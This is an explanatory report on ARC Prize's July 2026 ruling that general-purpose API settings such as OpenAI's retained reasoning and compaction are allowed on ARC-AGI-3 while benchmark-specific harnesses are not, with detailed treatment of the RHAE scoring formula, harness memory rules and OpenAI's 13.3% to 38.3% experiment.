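# ARC Prize's ruling on API settings and custom harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

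## What ARC-AGI-3 measures and how a model is connected to it

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation that runs the benchmark, ruled in July 2026 that testers may turn on general-purpose settings that a model's provider offers to all its customers, but may not use software made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. The ruling mattered because OpenAI had just shown, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that two such settings raised the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The foundation's own test, which used unpublished games and left those settings off, had produced a score of 7.8%.

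### ARC Prize and its games

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, in April 2024. Greg Kamradt is president of the nonprofit, which is funded by donations from individuals, foundations and AI labs. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* gives donors no access to unpublished games and no influence over what the foundation tests or when it publishes. Three outside academics (Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia) review the testing methods, but not each result.

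The ARC-AGI series began in 2019, when Chollet introduced a set of static puzzles. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. ARC-AGI-3 replaces these puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation built the games to measure how far current models fall short of that.

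A person playing one of the games sees a coloured board, while a model receives the board as text. Each state of the board, which ARC Prize calls a frame, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Every cell holds one of 16 colour codes, so a frame contains 4,096 codes. Sometimes several frames arrive together as a short animation. The model also receives the current level and the actions the game currently accepts.

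A game can use up to seven actions besides a reset. In ARC Prize's documentation, ACTION1 to ACTION4 correspond loosely to up, down, left and right. ACTION5 is a game-specific action, such as rotating or attaching an object. ACTION6 clicks one cell, which the model specifies with two coordinates between 0 and 63. The model is not told which cells respond to clicks. ACTION7 undoes the last move.

The system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, opens with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It then explains how to reply, but not what counts as winning. The designers also kept letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games, so that outside knowledge would be of little use. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one public game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. A model playing tu93 isn't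 given that description, so it has to compare successive frames to work out which cells it controls, which ones are a patrol, and where it should go.

The board changes only when the player acts, so reaction speed does not matter. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. Memory is therefore part of the task, because a player who has forgotten how a door worked on level 2 will need extra moves to work it out again on level 5.

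ARC Prize had members of the public play the same games at a test centre in San Francisco, with around ten people per game and one attempt each. They received the same prompt and list of actions as the models, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of its players finished it.

### The score

The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). It compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a person needed. An action is any move or input that affects the game. Reasoning, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count, so longer reasoning does not itself lower the score.

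For level *l* of game *e*, let *a* be the model's action count and *h* the human baseline. ARC Prize ranks the people who completed that level by how few actions they took and uses the upper median, which is the third-placed player when four or five people finished. In the technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation caps the ratio of *h* to *a* at 1.15 and squares the result:

$$S_l = \left[\min(h/a,\; 1.15)\right]^2$$

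Squaring the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions increases the penalty for extra actions. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, instead of the 50% it would get without squaring.

The game score is a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Take a game with *n* levels, of which the model completes the first *k*. Let $W_n = 1 + 2 + \dots + n$ be the sum of all the weights and $W_k$ the sum for the completed levels alone. The score is then

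$$E_e = \min\left(\frac{W_k}{W_n},\; \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + nS_n}{W_n}\right)$$

Levels that the model did not complete score zero. The left-hand term is a ceiling: however brilliantly a model plays the early levels, it cannot earn more than the weighted share of levels it finished. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games in the set *D*:

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

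To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. The paper gives an example in which a person needs 10 actions, a model needs 100, and the level score is 1%. This could not occur in an official run, because the run would end at 50 actions.

The paper sets *n* = 5, although its design rules require at least six levels and the public games have between six and ten. The formula works for any number of levels. It squares the ratio after capping it, so a level completed very efficiently could score 1.15², or about 1.32, whereas ARC Prize's scoring documentation puts the maximum at 1.15. With either maximum, the ceiling on the game score keeps the total at or below 100%.

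Here is a game of five levels with invented action counts.

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | stopped at 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15 and the last column to 3.03, so the game score is 3.03/15, or 20.2%. The ceiling for completing three levels is 6/15, or 40%, and has no effect here.

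Now suppose the model retains a little more of what it has learned. It finishes level 3 in 40 actions instead of 60 and also completes level 4, in 50 actions. Those two levels now contribute 1.69 and 2.56, and the game score more than doubles, to 43.5%. A fairly ordinary improvement in play can therefore produce a large jump in RHAE, particularly if it lets the model complete later levels.

The average person scores below 100%, because the baseline comes only from people who completed the level, and many did not. In the public game bp35, for example, only 2 of 14 players finished all the levels. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

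ARC Prize loosened the scoring slightly in April 2026. Until then, the baseline was the second-best player's performance, and the score for a level was capped at 100%. The foundation found that one player's lucky early choice could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. It estimated the overall effect of the change at about half a percentage point, which is far too small to matter for the July dispute.

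### Public, Semi-Private and fully private games

ARC Prize divides the 135 games into three sets. The public set has 25 games, which anyone can play and test on. The Semi-Private set has 55 unpublished games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. It is only semi-private because ARC Prize has to send the games to a provider's computers to test a model that runs there. Providers must agree to retain none of the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak over time. The fully private set has another 55 games, which ARC Prize reserves for its prize competition and shows to very few partners.

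A verified score is one that ARC Prize measured itself on games it has not published. For GPT-5.6 Sol, those games were the Semi-Private set. Each verified score comes from a single run, so it does not show how much the result would vary between runs.

Public scores do not qualify because developers can study the public games and prepare for them. OpenAI's 13.3% and 38.3% are both public-set results, so they can be compared with each other but not directly with the verified 7.8%.

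ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its technical paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones, for both people and AI, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize expects Semi-Private scores to be higher than public ones. With ARC Prize's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones, which fits the paper better. One model's results are hardly enough to work out a rate for converting scores between the two sets.

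### One turn of a game

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol has made twelve moves in a game and is about to make its thirteenth. The **model** takes in text and produces text. It is not connected directly to the game, so it cannot press a button itself. It also starts each request afresh, so it can use information from the first twelve moves only if the request includes that information or points to a copy stored by the provider.

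The model runs on OpenAI's computers, and outsiders use it through an **API** (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The API has settings that let customers choose, for example, how much reasoning the model does and what happens when a conversation grows too long.

The **harness** is the software between the game and the API. It sends the model its observations, manages its memory and passes on its actions. On each move, the harness takes the latest frame from the game, writes it out as text, adds whatever it has kept of the earlier conversation and sends everything through the API. It then looks for an action in the model's reply. The tool that ARC Prize describes in *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* accepts either ordinary text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action, such as ACTION6 (a click) with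 the coordinates 32 and 32. The harness forwards the action to the game, which returns a new frame for the next move.

Before it replies, the model works through the position in **private reasoning**. It might note that the block in the corner moved when it chose ACTION3, guess that it controls the block, and plan to steer it towards a gap in the wall. The harness receives only the finished reply, which may be just an action and a brief comment. Whether the model can still see its plan on later moves depends on the options the API offers and on whether the harness uses them. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the reasoning after every action.

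The **context window** is the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once, measured in tokens, the small units a model breaks text into. These games fill it quickly. According to OpenAI, its models use about one token for each character of a grid, so a hundred frames of 4,096 codes would take more than 400,000 tokens. Eventually some text must be removed, and the harness, or an API feature that the harness switches on, determines which. The official harness deleted the oldest messages.

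Even the simplest test of a model on ARC-AGI-3 needs a program that sends frames to the model and returns its actions to the game, and whoever writes that program decides what the model gets to remember. ARC Prize states in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* that its official leaderboard "will not use a harness", but by this it means elaborate harnesses, with strategies or tools that someone has chosen for the games.

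### Timeline

The July dispute concerned scores far below today's. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the best models of October and November 2026 stand between 97% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The events that led there from the launch were these:

- **25 March 2026:** ARC Prize announces ARC-AGI-3. Every leading model it has tested scores below 1%, as reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.
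- **9 July:** GPT-5.6 Sol enters ARC Prize's results table with a verified score of 7.78%, usually rounded to 7.8%.
- **24 July:** Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 sets a record with a verified 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).
- **29 July:** OpenAI publishes its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set, 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with the two API settings.
- **Shortly afterwards:** Chollet replies that general-purpose API settings are acceptable and custom harnesses are not.
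- **2 September:** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra enters ARC Prize's results table. With this model ARC Prize begins to report results from two harnesses side by side: Astra scores 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

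## What the official harness discarded and what OpenAI's two settings kept

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had succeeded at tasks that look harder. It had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had an even lower verified score on ARC-AGI-3, 0.4%.

ARC Prize had already offered an explanation for that earlier failure in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but failed to build on it. In one game it noticed the mirrored movement, but instead of acting on this, it compared the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble condensing its observations into a theory. This analysis prompted OpenAI to look at GPT-5.6 Sol's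 attempts. OpenAI too found that its model spent a long time on each move and made little progress, but it traced much of the confusion to the harness's memory rules.

### The official harness, turn by turn

The official harness's first request contained the system prompt and the opening frame. The second repeated both and added the model's first reply and the new frame. Each later request added one more reply and one more frame.

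The system prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." But the reply doesn't include the model's private reasoning, and the prompt includes no warning that this reasoning will be discarded. If the model thought at length about how a maze worked and then answered "ACTION4, moving right", only those three words carried over to the next turn. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and insights behind them.

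The harness also records each run for people to study, but the recording doesn't help the model during play. ARC Prize's current tool keeps the model's full responses on the tester's machine and sends a trimmed copy to ARC Prize's server.

According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, its API also discarded old reasoning by default for every model before GPT-5.6. It carried forward the visible conversation but left out reasoning from earlier turns. The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had used an older, completions-style API that lacked the newer memory features. If it had, ARC Prize may not have made a separate decision to discard the reasoning, since that API could not keep it.

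The harness also limited the conversation to 175,000 characters. Past that point, it deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones, a method known as rolling truncation. A frame has 4,096 colour codes, so even at one character per code the limit leaves room for only 42 frames. Replies and animations reduce that number further. By the end of a 200-move game, the model had access to at most about a fifth of the game.

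Rolling truncation also keeps the model's context allowance almost full after the first 40 or so moves, and OpenAI notes that models perform slightly worse with a fuller context window.

### The same turns through the Responses API

OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the newer of its two main interfaces for developers. Each response has an ID. On the next turn, the harness can send just the new frame and that ID, and OpenAI's servers supply the earlier conversation from their stored copy.

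With retained reasoning, that earlier conversation also includes GPT-5.6's private reasoning. The API does not return the text of this reasoning to the harness, but the model can use it when choosing its next move. OpenAI calls retained reasoning a setting, although it is on by default for GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's guide, it has an effect only if a request has access to the earlier responses, so in practice "enabling" it meant linking each request to the previous one.

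OpenAI stores these responses for 30 days by default, according to its guide to conversation state. This hardly matters for the public games, but ARC Prize does not let providers retain data from its unpublished ones. Developers can avoid the problem by turning storage off. The API then returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and the harness sends it back with the next request.

Compaction replaces rolling truncation. When the conversation crosses a token threshold set by the developer, OpenAI's servers condense the earlier material into a single encrypted item and remove the original from the model's context, which frees plenty of space for the model to continue playing. According to OpenAI's compaction guide, the item carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" in fewer tokens.

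Compaction also loses information, since a summary leaves things out. But rolling truncation removes whatever is oldest, including the explanation of a rule that still applies, whereas compaction can drop forty uninformative frames and keep the rule. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how well compaction does this in a given game, because the condensed item is unreadable.

The two settings also affect each other. Reasoning takes up a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response in the context window, so a harness that retains it will reach the limit sooner. With rolling truncation, retained reasoning would push old frames out faster. Compaction is therefore more valuable when reasoning is retained than when it is discarded.

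### What survives to turn 50

In a hypothetical game, the new frame on turn 5 shows that the model's last step, onto a grey square, opened a door across the board. The model concludes in its private reasoning that the grey square is a switch. In its visible reply, it writes only "Heading for the gap", followed by ACTION1.

In the official harness, the conclusion is gone by turn 6, but the conversation still contains the frames from before and after the door opened. The model can compare them and work out the rule again, which takes more reasoning but no extra moves. It has to do this on every turn when the rule matters, and it may come to a different conclusion the next time.

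By turn 50, the two frames are gone too, and the oldest frame still available to the model comes from turn 9 or later. If the model then reaches a second door, it has no record of how it opened the first and has to experiment, so this time the loss adds moves. Suppose the human baseline for the level is 30 actions and the model could have matched it, but takes 15 more to rediscover the switch. Its score for the level falls from 100% to (30/45)², or 44%.

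The model could have prevented this by writing "grey square opens door" in its reply. The harness would have kept this note only until it became one of the oldest messages, so the model would have had to repeat the note before it was dropped to keep the rule until turn 50.

On turn 6 in OpenAI's harness, the model still has its conclusion and doesn't need to work it out again. By turn 50, compaction has probably happened at least once, and the model still has the rule if the condensed item includes it.

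| From turn 5 | Official harness, turn 30 | Official harness, turn 50 | OpenAI's harness, turn 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames showing the door open | Visible | Deleted | Condensed |
| Move and short note | Visible | Deleted, unless the model repeated the note | Condensed |
| Conclusion that the square is a switch | Discarded after turn 5 | Discarded after turn 5 | Condensed |

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested this kind of loss directly, using short synthetic tasks instead of ARC-AGI-3 games. A small OpenAI model, gpt-6-luna, saw a fact early and later needed it to choose among ten options. With the full history, it chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness deleted the oldest turns but the model could look the fact up again, it did so and was still right every time. When it could not look up the deleted fact, it was right in 15 of 200 episodes,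 about what guessing would achieve.

Lencevicius then added a sentence to the prompt inviting the model to write down any information to carry forward. ARC Prize's harness had the same sentence by September 2026. Success on the unrecoverable facts rose from 7.5% to only 28.5%, because the model's notes contained the needed fact in 21.5% of episodes. Whenever the fact was in the notes, the model used it. Notes can therefore preserve the facts a model needs, but the model has to identify early on which ones will matter later.

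ARC-AGI-3 games fall between these two conditions. A player can often go back and try the switch again, but every extra step lowers the score.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public set at "max", its highest reasoning effort. Retained reasoning and compaction together raised the model's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

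The drop in output tokens fits the switch example. The API counts private reasoning as output, so a model that works out the same rule every turn uses many output tokens. OpenAI observed that once GPT-5.6 Sol could remember its earlier thoughts, it spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It played better with less reasoning per move, which suggests that the official harness had not been showing the limits of its ability to reason.

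OpenAI roughly estimates that the average human tester scores 48%. The model's score rose from a little over a quarter of that to about four-fifths.

OpenAI illustrated the change with a video of one six-level game. No frontier model on ARC Prize's leaderboard for that game had solved any level beyond the first. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six. OpenAI presumably picked the game because the contrast was so stark, and the model's 38.3% average means it still did badly on many other games.

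### Limits of the experiment

OpenAI designed and ran the test, and it stood to benefit from a higher score. But outsiders can repeat the comparison, since the public games and the Responses API are open to them. ARC Prize also later measured a large gain from the same kind of change with GPT-6 Astra.

The official harness also had a limit of 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's had a limit of 175,000 tokens. In ordinary English a token covers several characters, so OpenAI's limit would normally be far looser. OpenAI replies that nearly all the text consists of grids, where a token is about one character. That seems right for the frames. OpenAI's limit is looser for written reasoning, but the official harness kept no private reasoning at all, and in OpenAI's version the reasoning and the frames count toward the same limit. The change of unit is unlikely to account for much of the 25-point rise.

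Rebuilding a harness can change more than memory. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists other things a harness controls, including whether the model receives images or symbols, which tools it has and how it organises its planning. OpenAI reports that each action in its tests returned only a text version of the frame and the current level, and that the model could not see its score. The improvement therefore did not come from a better view of the board or from feedback on the score.

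More importantly, OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings. It describes retained reasoning as the first improvement and compaction as the next, but the 25 points might come mostly from one of them, or from the way they work together.

Lencevicius tried to separate such effects for a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. The starting point was the harness that ARC Prize was using by September, which also deleted the oldest messages beyond 175,000 characters and sent back only visible text. Lencevicius then changed one component at a time:

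| Old messages | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Yes | Discarded | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | Discarded | 63.1% |
| Summarised | No | Discarded | 36.3% |
| Summarised | No | Retained | 71.8% |

When the prompt invited the model to take notes, replacing deletion with summaries produced most of the improvement. Without that invitation, retained reasoning also made a large difference. Notes and retained reasoning may partly substitute for each other.

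These figures are too unreliable to show how much of OpenAI's 25 points came from each setting. Lencevicius counted one run per game and configuration, and chose games where the published gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses was already large. Replacing just one run with an earlier one would raise the 36.3% to 49.7% and cut retained reasoning's share of the total gain from 57% to 35%.

OpenAI also did not report how many runs its scores were based on. Scores can vary widely between runs. In Lencevicius's study, the same model with the same harness scored 58% on one attempt at a game and 18% on another. Averaging over 25 games reduces this variation considerably, because a 40-point swing in one game moves the overall score by only 1.6 points. Chance could easily have shifted 13.3% or 38.3% by a few points, but producing the whole difference between them would take unlikely luck in many games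 at once.

The cost is also missing, and it can't be inferred from the sixfold drop in output tokens because customers pay for input too. When a request points to a previous response, OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in the chain. The new setup may well have been cheaper anyway, because providers discount input that repeats the beginning of a recent request. Rolling truncation keeps changing that beginning, which loses the discount. In Lencevicius's synthetic tasks, deleting old turns used fewer tokens than keeping the full history but cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much with gpt-6-luna.

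The public games had been available for four months when OpenAI published its results, and GPT-5.6 Sol's training data may have included discussions of them. Any such knowledge would have been available with both harnesses, so this possibility casts more doubt on whether 38.3% measures skill at unfamiliar games than on whether the settings helped.

### OpenAI's case for the settings

OpenAI argues that the official harness tested GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions it had not prepared the model for. The company trains its models to reason privately before they reply, keeps that reasoning in the conversation and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, work the same way. Training with this kind of memory does little to teach a model to write everything important into its visible replies, which the official harness depended on.

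This is a good argument that 38.3% is closer than 13.3% to what a customer would get from the model on such games, but it does not show that the lower score was a mistake. ARC Prize kept its harness generic to make models' shortcomings easier to see and comparisons between them fairer. Relying on a provider's memory features could reasonably count as a shortcoming, since a person with a notebook would cope quite well with the official harness's rules.

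The settings' effect also depends on the task. OpenAI's earlier guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, reported that including past reasoning improved results by only about 3% on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems. This is probably because a coding model can reopen the files it has been working on, much as gpt-6-luna could look up the fact it had forgotten. In a puzzle game, what the model has learned about the rules exists only in the conversation.

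Based on the experiment, OpenAI recommends that developers use the Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions API, retain reasoning and turn on compaction. It urges people comparing models to rely on evaluations that use these settings, which it says best match real-world use. OpenAI also says it had at least once before traced a surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

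That is sensible advice for someone choosing a model to build a product with, but it creates a problem for a benchmark because the settings are OpenAI's own. Other companies have different memory features, or none, so an evaluation that uses each provider's best option compares those features along with the models. ARC Prize had to decide whether it could accept such a comparison.

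## What Chollet allowed and what he ruled out

ARC Prize first replied to OpenAI that it uses one standardised approach for official scores, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. Chollet then took a more permissive position in public comments, which The Decoder added to its article on the dispute. He must have commented within about a day of OpenAI's post of 29 July 2026, because Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026), a company blog post dated 30 July, discusses what he said.

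Chollet designed the benchmark, co-founded ARC Prize and sits on its board, so his opinion was influential. But he was commenting publicly on another organisation's results, and ARC Prize did not change its written policy until September, when it began to report two kinds of score.

### The wording

Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge about the benchmark format". He allowed general-purpose API settings that are both "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and "available to all API users".

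The phrase "custom-made to solve the benchmark" concerns the purpose of a harness. Someone who has watched models fail at these games could write a program that lists every cell that changed between two frames, or one that makes the model try each button once before it plans anything. The score would then partly measure the programmer's insight. The words "to solve" matter because ARC Prize also wrote its own test software for these games, which runs them and leaves the solving to the model. *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* presents that software as a repeatable way to measure models from different providers.

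OpenAI also had to write new code to connect the games to its Responses API, and The Decoder called the result a "custom harness". Chollet's answer makes sense only if he was judging the new code by the help it gave the model. That help came from the two settings.

"Knowledge about the benchmark format" concerns what a harness contains, regardless of who made it or why. Someone could write in the prompt that the first level is a tutorial, or that later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. People at the test centre had to use actions to find such things out. Taken literally, the phrase would exclude every harness, because even the official one has to write out the board and recognise valid actions. Chollet presumably meant knowledge that helps the model play and that other players don't get.

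He had used the same criterion in March, on the benchmark's first day. In the comments on lairv's Hacker News post *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, about a harness whose makers described it as general, Chollet replied that the harness was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts. Another user complained that ARC Prize's paper never defined what counted as valid, and a third asked whether ChatGPT's built-in tool calls made it a harness too. Chollet's July statement partly answered them.

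A permitted setting must not have been developed for ARC-AGI-3. This requirement prevents a provider from building an aid for the benchmark and then listing it as a product feature. Outsiders can rarely check why a company built something, but OpenAI also uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, where they help with long conversations and programming work. This suggests that OpenAI didn't build them for the benchmark.

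Availability is much easier to check, since anyone with an account can try the setting. This condition keeps a lab from getting a score with a version of its system that customers can't buy, and it lets other people repeat the test. Availability is also indirect evidence of purpose, because a feature that a company offers to all its customers usually has to be useful for their work. ARC Prize reasons similarly in its current testing policy, which requires a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month, on the grounds that a product with that many paying uses is less likely to overfit to a benchmark.

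ARC Prize sometimes tests models before release, when ordinary customers cannot use the model or any new settings that come with it. In those cases, the condition only makes sense if it applies to what customers get at launch.

A setup can meet one condition and fail another. Apart from the first row, the cases below are hypothetical.

| Setup | Under Chollet's wording | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's retained reasoning and compaction | Allowed | General features, open to all API users |
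| Compaction that a provider tuned for grid games and then offered to everyone | Not allowed | Open to all, but developed for the benchmark |
| A memory feature that a lab built for office work and uses only in-house | Not allowed | General, but closed to API users |
| An existing coding agent with a page of hints about ARC-AGI-3 levels | Barred | Not custom-made, but has knowledge of the format |
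| A note-keeping program written to win the games, with no information about their format | Barred | Custom-made to solve the benchmark |
| General agent software on the tester's computer, with no knowledge of the games | Unclear | Fits neither description |

Chollet's two sentences don't settle the case in the last row. Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, are general products that nobody made for ARC-AGI-3, but they are also much more than an API setting. According to Noqta, ARC Prize wanted its main leaderboard entries to show a model with its reasoning settings and to leave out full agents. Noqta gives no quotation for this, and its post is a weak source for ARC Prize's views. But the account fits the foundation's refusal to give models tools in official tests, so ARC Prize would probably have excluded a complete coding agent.

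Chollet's restrictions apply only to official scores, so people can still publish results from other harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores, but ARC Prize asks for those submissions to be "general purpose and reproducible" too and reserves the right to decide which ones qualify.

### Parity and cost

Chollet added that ARC Prize had already had "a lot of back and forth" with OpenAI about how best to test its models, especially about compaction, so the foundation knew about the feature before OpenAI's post. He was pleased that OpenAI was "starting to figure out the answer", which suggests that he saw the right way to test these models as an open question that the provider should help answer. In these remarks he did not explain why ARC Prize had gone ahead without compaction.

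Chollet also acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if providers use different settings, since a gap between two models' scores may then be partly due to the settings. He considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Readers can see from the reported settings that two scores come from different conditions, but not how much of the gap the settings caused. Measuring that requires running the same model under both settings, as OpenAI did on the public games and as ARC Prize began to do in September.

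Cost belongs in Chollet's condition because ARC Prize's leaderboard plots each score against the price of the run. If providers didn't have to report cost, they could raise their scores with expensive settings without readers noticing. OpenAI's July post met only half of the condition because it described the settings but not the cost.

### The reasoning behind the line

Well before the dispute, ARC Prize explained in its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that it wants the official leaderboard to help the public judge how close leading models are to human-level general intelligence. It defines general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for, a definition that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) traces to Chollet's 2019 work. A higher score is no longer good evidence of that ability if someone has prepared the system for ARC-AGI-3, so ARC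 Prize tries to discount such gains "to the extent possible".

ARC Prize distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, meaning preparation that raises a test score without a matching gain in general ability. In task-specific overfitting, the developer knows the particular games the system will play. ARC Prize released an extreme example, a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human players' moves. In domain-specific overfitting, the developer knows only what ARC-AGI-3 games are like in general, but can still train a model on thousands of similar synthetic games or write a harness full of strategies for such games.

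Testing on unpublished games protects against the first kind, since nobody can replay the solution to a game they have never seen. It protects much less against the second, because good general advice about ARC-AGI-3 may also work on the unpublished games. The foundation therefore needs a rule about harnesses even though it keeps its test games secret.

ARC Prize also had some experimental support. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains from engineered harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the harness did help on one unfamiliar game. That is arguably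 a better reason for the ban, because if harnesses never helped on unfamiliar games, keeping the test games secret would be enough protection.

ARC Prize said it would instead report on systems that have "not been specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3" and that run behind a general-purpose API. Chollet later drew the same distinction when he ruled out special preparation and accepted what comes with the API.

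The paper says such a test measures **developer-aware generalisation**, a term from Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A system shows it by handling a situation that is new to both the system and its developers. For example, a harness's author might play several of the public games and then add the advice "if a door is closed, look for a switch". When a model using that harness meets its first door, the situation is new to the model but not to the author, who has supplied part of the answer. By this standard, the model's success doesn't count as generalisation, or at least not fully. ARC Prize compares its ideal test to a person walking into the test centre for the first time without any briefing on strategy.

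Retained reasoning meets this standard fairly easily. It contains no built-in advice about doors or switches, and any record that a grey square opens a door comes from the model's own play. Compaction is a little harder to judge because some process has to select what to keep, and a provider could in principle train that process on similar games, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did.

Chollet's wording is looser than the paper's in one respect. He asked what a setting was developed for, but not who turned it on or what they knew. ARC Prize's definition of task-specific overfitting includes a harness "specifically configured by someone with knowledge of the public environments". OpenAI's staff had studied GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at the games before they switched on the two settings and ran the model on the public set, so a strict reader could object to the 38.3% score under that definition.

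That seems reasonable in OpenAI's case. The company recommends the same settings to API developers generally, and a tester who had never heard of ARC-AGI-3 could have chosen them from the documentation. The objection would be stronger if a tester tried fifty compaction thresholds on the public games and kept the one with the highest score. Chollet's wording doesn't address that case, in which each threshold is a general-purpose option open to everyone but the final choice is fitted to the benchmark.

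His distinction also doesn't cover how the model itself was trained. ARC Prize found that when Google's Gemini 3 reasoned about the earlier static puzzles, it used the correct colour for each number code, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on plenty of ARC-AGI data. Training can therefore give a model knowledge of the test's format even when the harness contains none.

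### A clarification or a looser rule

The technical paper left considerable room for features like OpenAI's. ARC Prize would not give models any tools, but it accepted that a model might use its own tools behind the API, where outsiders cannot inspect them. It even expected the best general ideas from harness research to move behind the API. Its example was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. According to ARC Prize, this started as an outside harness around GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. Compaction is similar, since a harness can summarise old messages on the tester's computer, and OpenAI's API does something similar on the company's servers.

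The paper specified the same system prompt for every model to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI's two settings do not require a different prompt, so going by the paper alone, Chollet mostly clarified a rule ARC Prize already had.

The foundation's testing policy was stricter. As people quoted it in spring 2026, it called for extremely generic, minimal prompts and excluded client-side harnesses, hand-crafted tools and any "tailored model configuration". Retained reasoning and compaction run on OpenAI's servers, so the ban on client-side harnesses, which run on the tester's computer, did not clearly cover them. The ban on tailored configuration would have ruled out the two settings if "tailored" meant tailored to a particular provider's model, but not if it meant tailored to the benchmark.

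ARC Prize's first reply to OpenAI followed the second interpretation by defending an approach without provider-specific settings. The foundation had a serious reason to prefer a common procedure, which removes many of the differences between testers. When it introduced its verified scores in November 2025, it argued that testers often use different prompts and data, which makes it impossible to compare their results directly.

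The ruling cannot remove every difference in how models are tested. ARC Prize's tests already specify a reasoning level and token limits for each model, and those options differ between providers. Testing every model the same way can also affect them unequally. If ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through the older completions-style API, as The Decoder thought possible, that model went without features that Anthropic's API already offered.

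The comparison with people is also an argument for the settings. ARC Prize says it aims to give people and models the same testing procedure, so that no test-taker benefits from extra information or strategy. Its human testers had no scratch pad, as ARC Prize later pointed out, but they could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after every action cannot do this.

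For ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize still follows what it calls a "stateless-client philosophy", in which the tester's software keeps no memory for the model. This hardly limits a model on a static puzzle, where it receives the examples and returns one answer grid, but severely restricts it in a long game.

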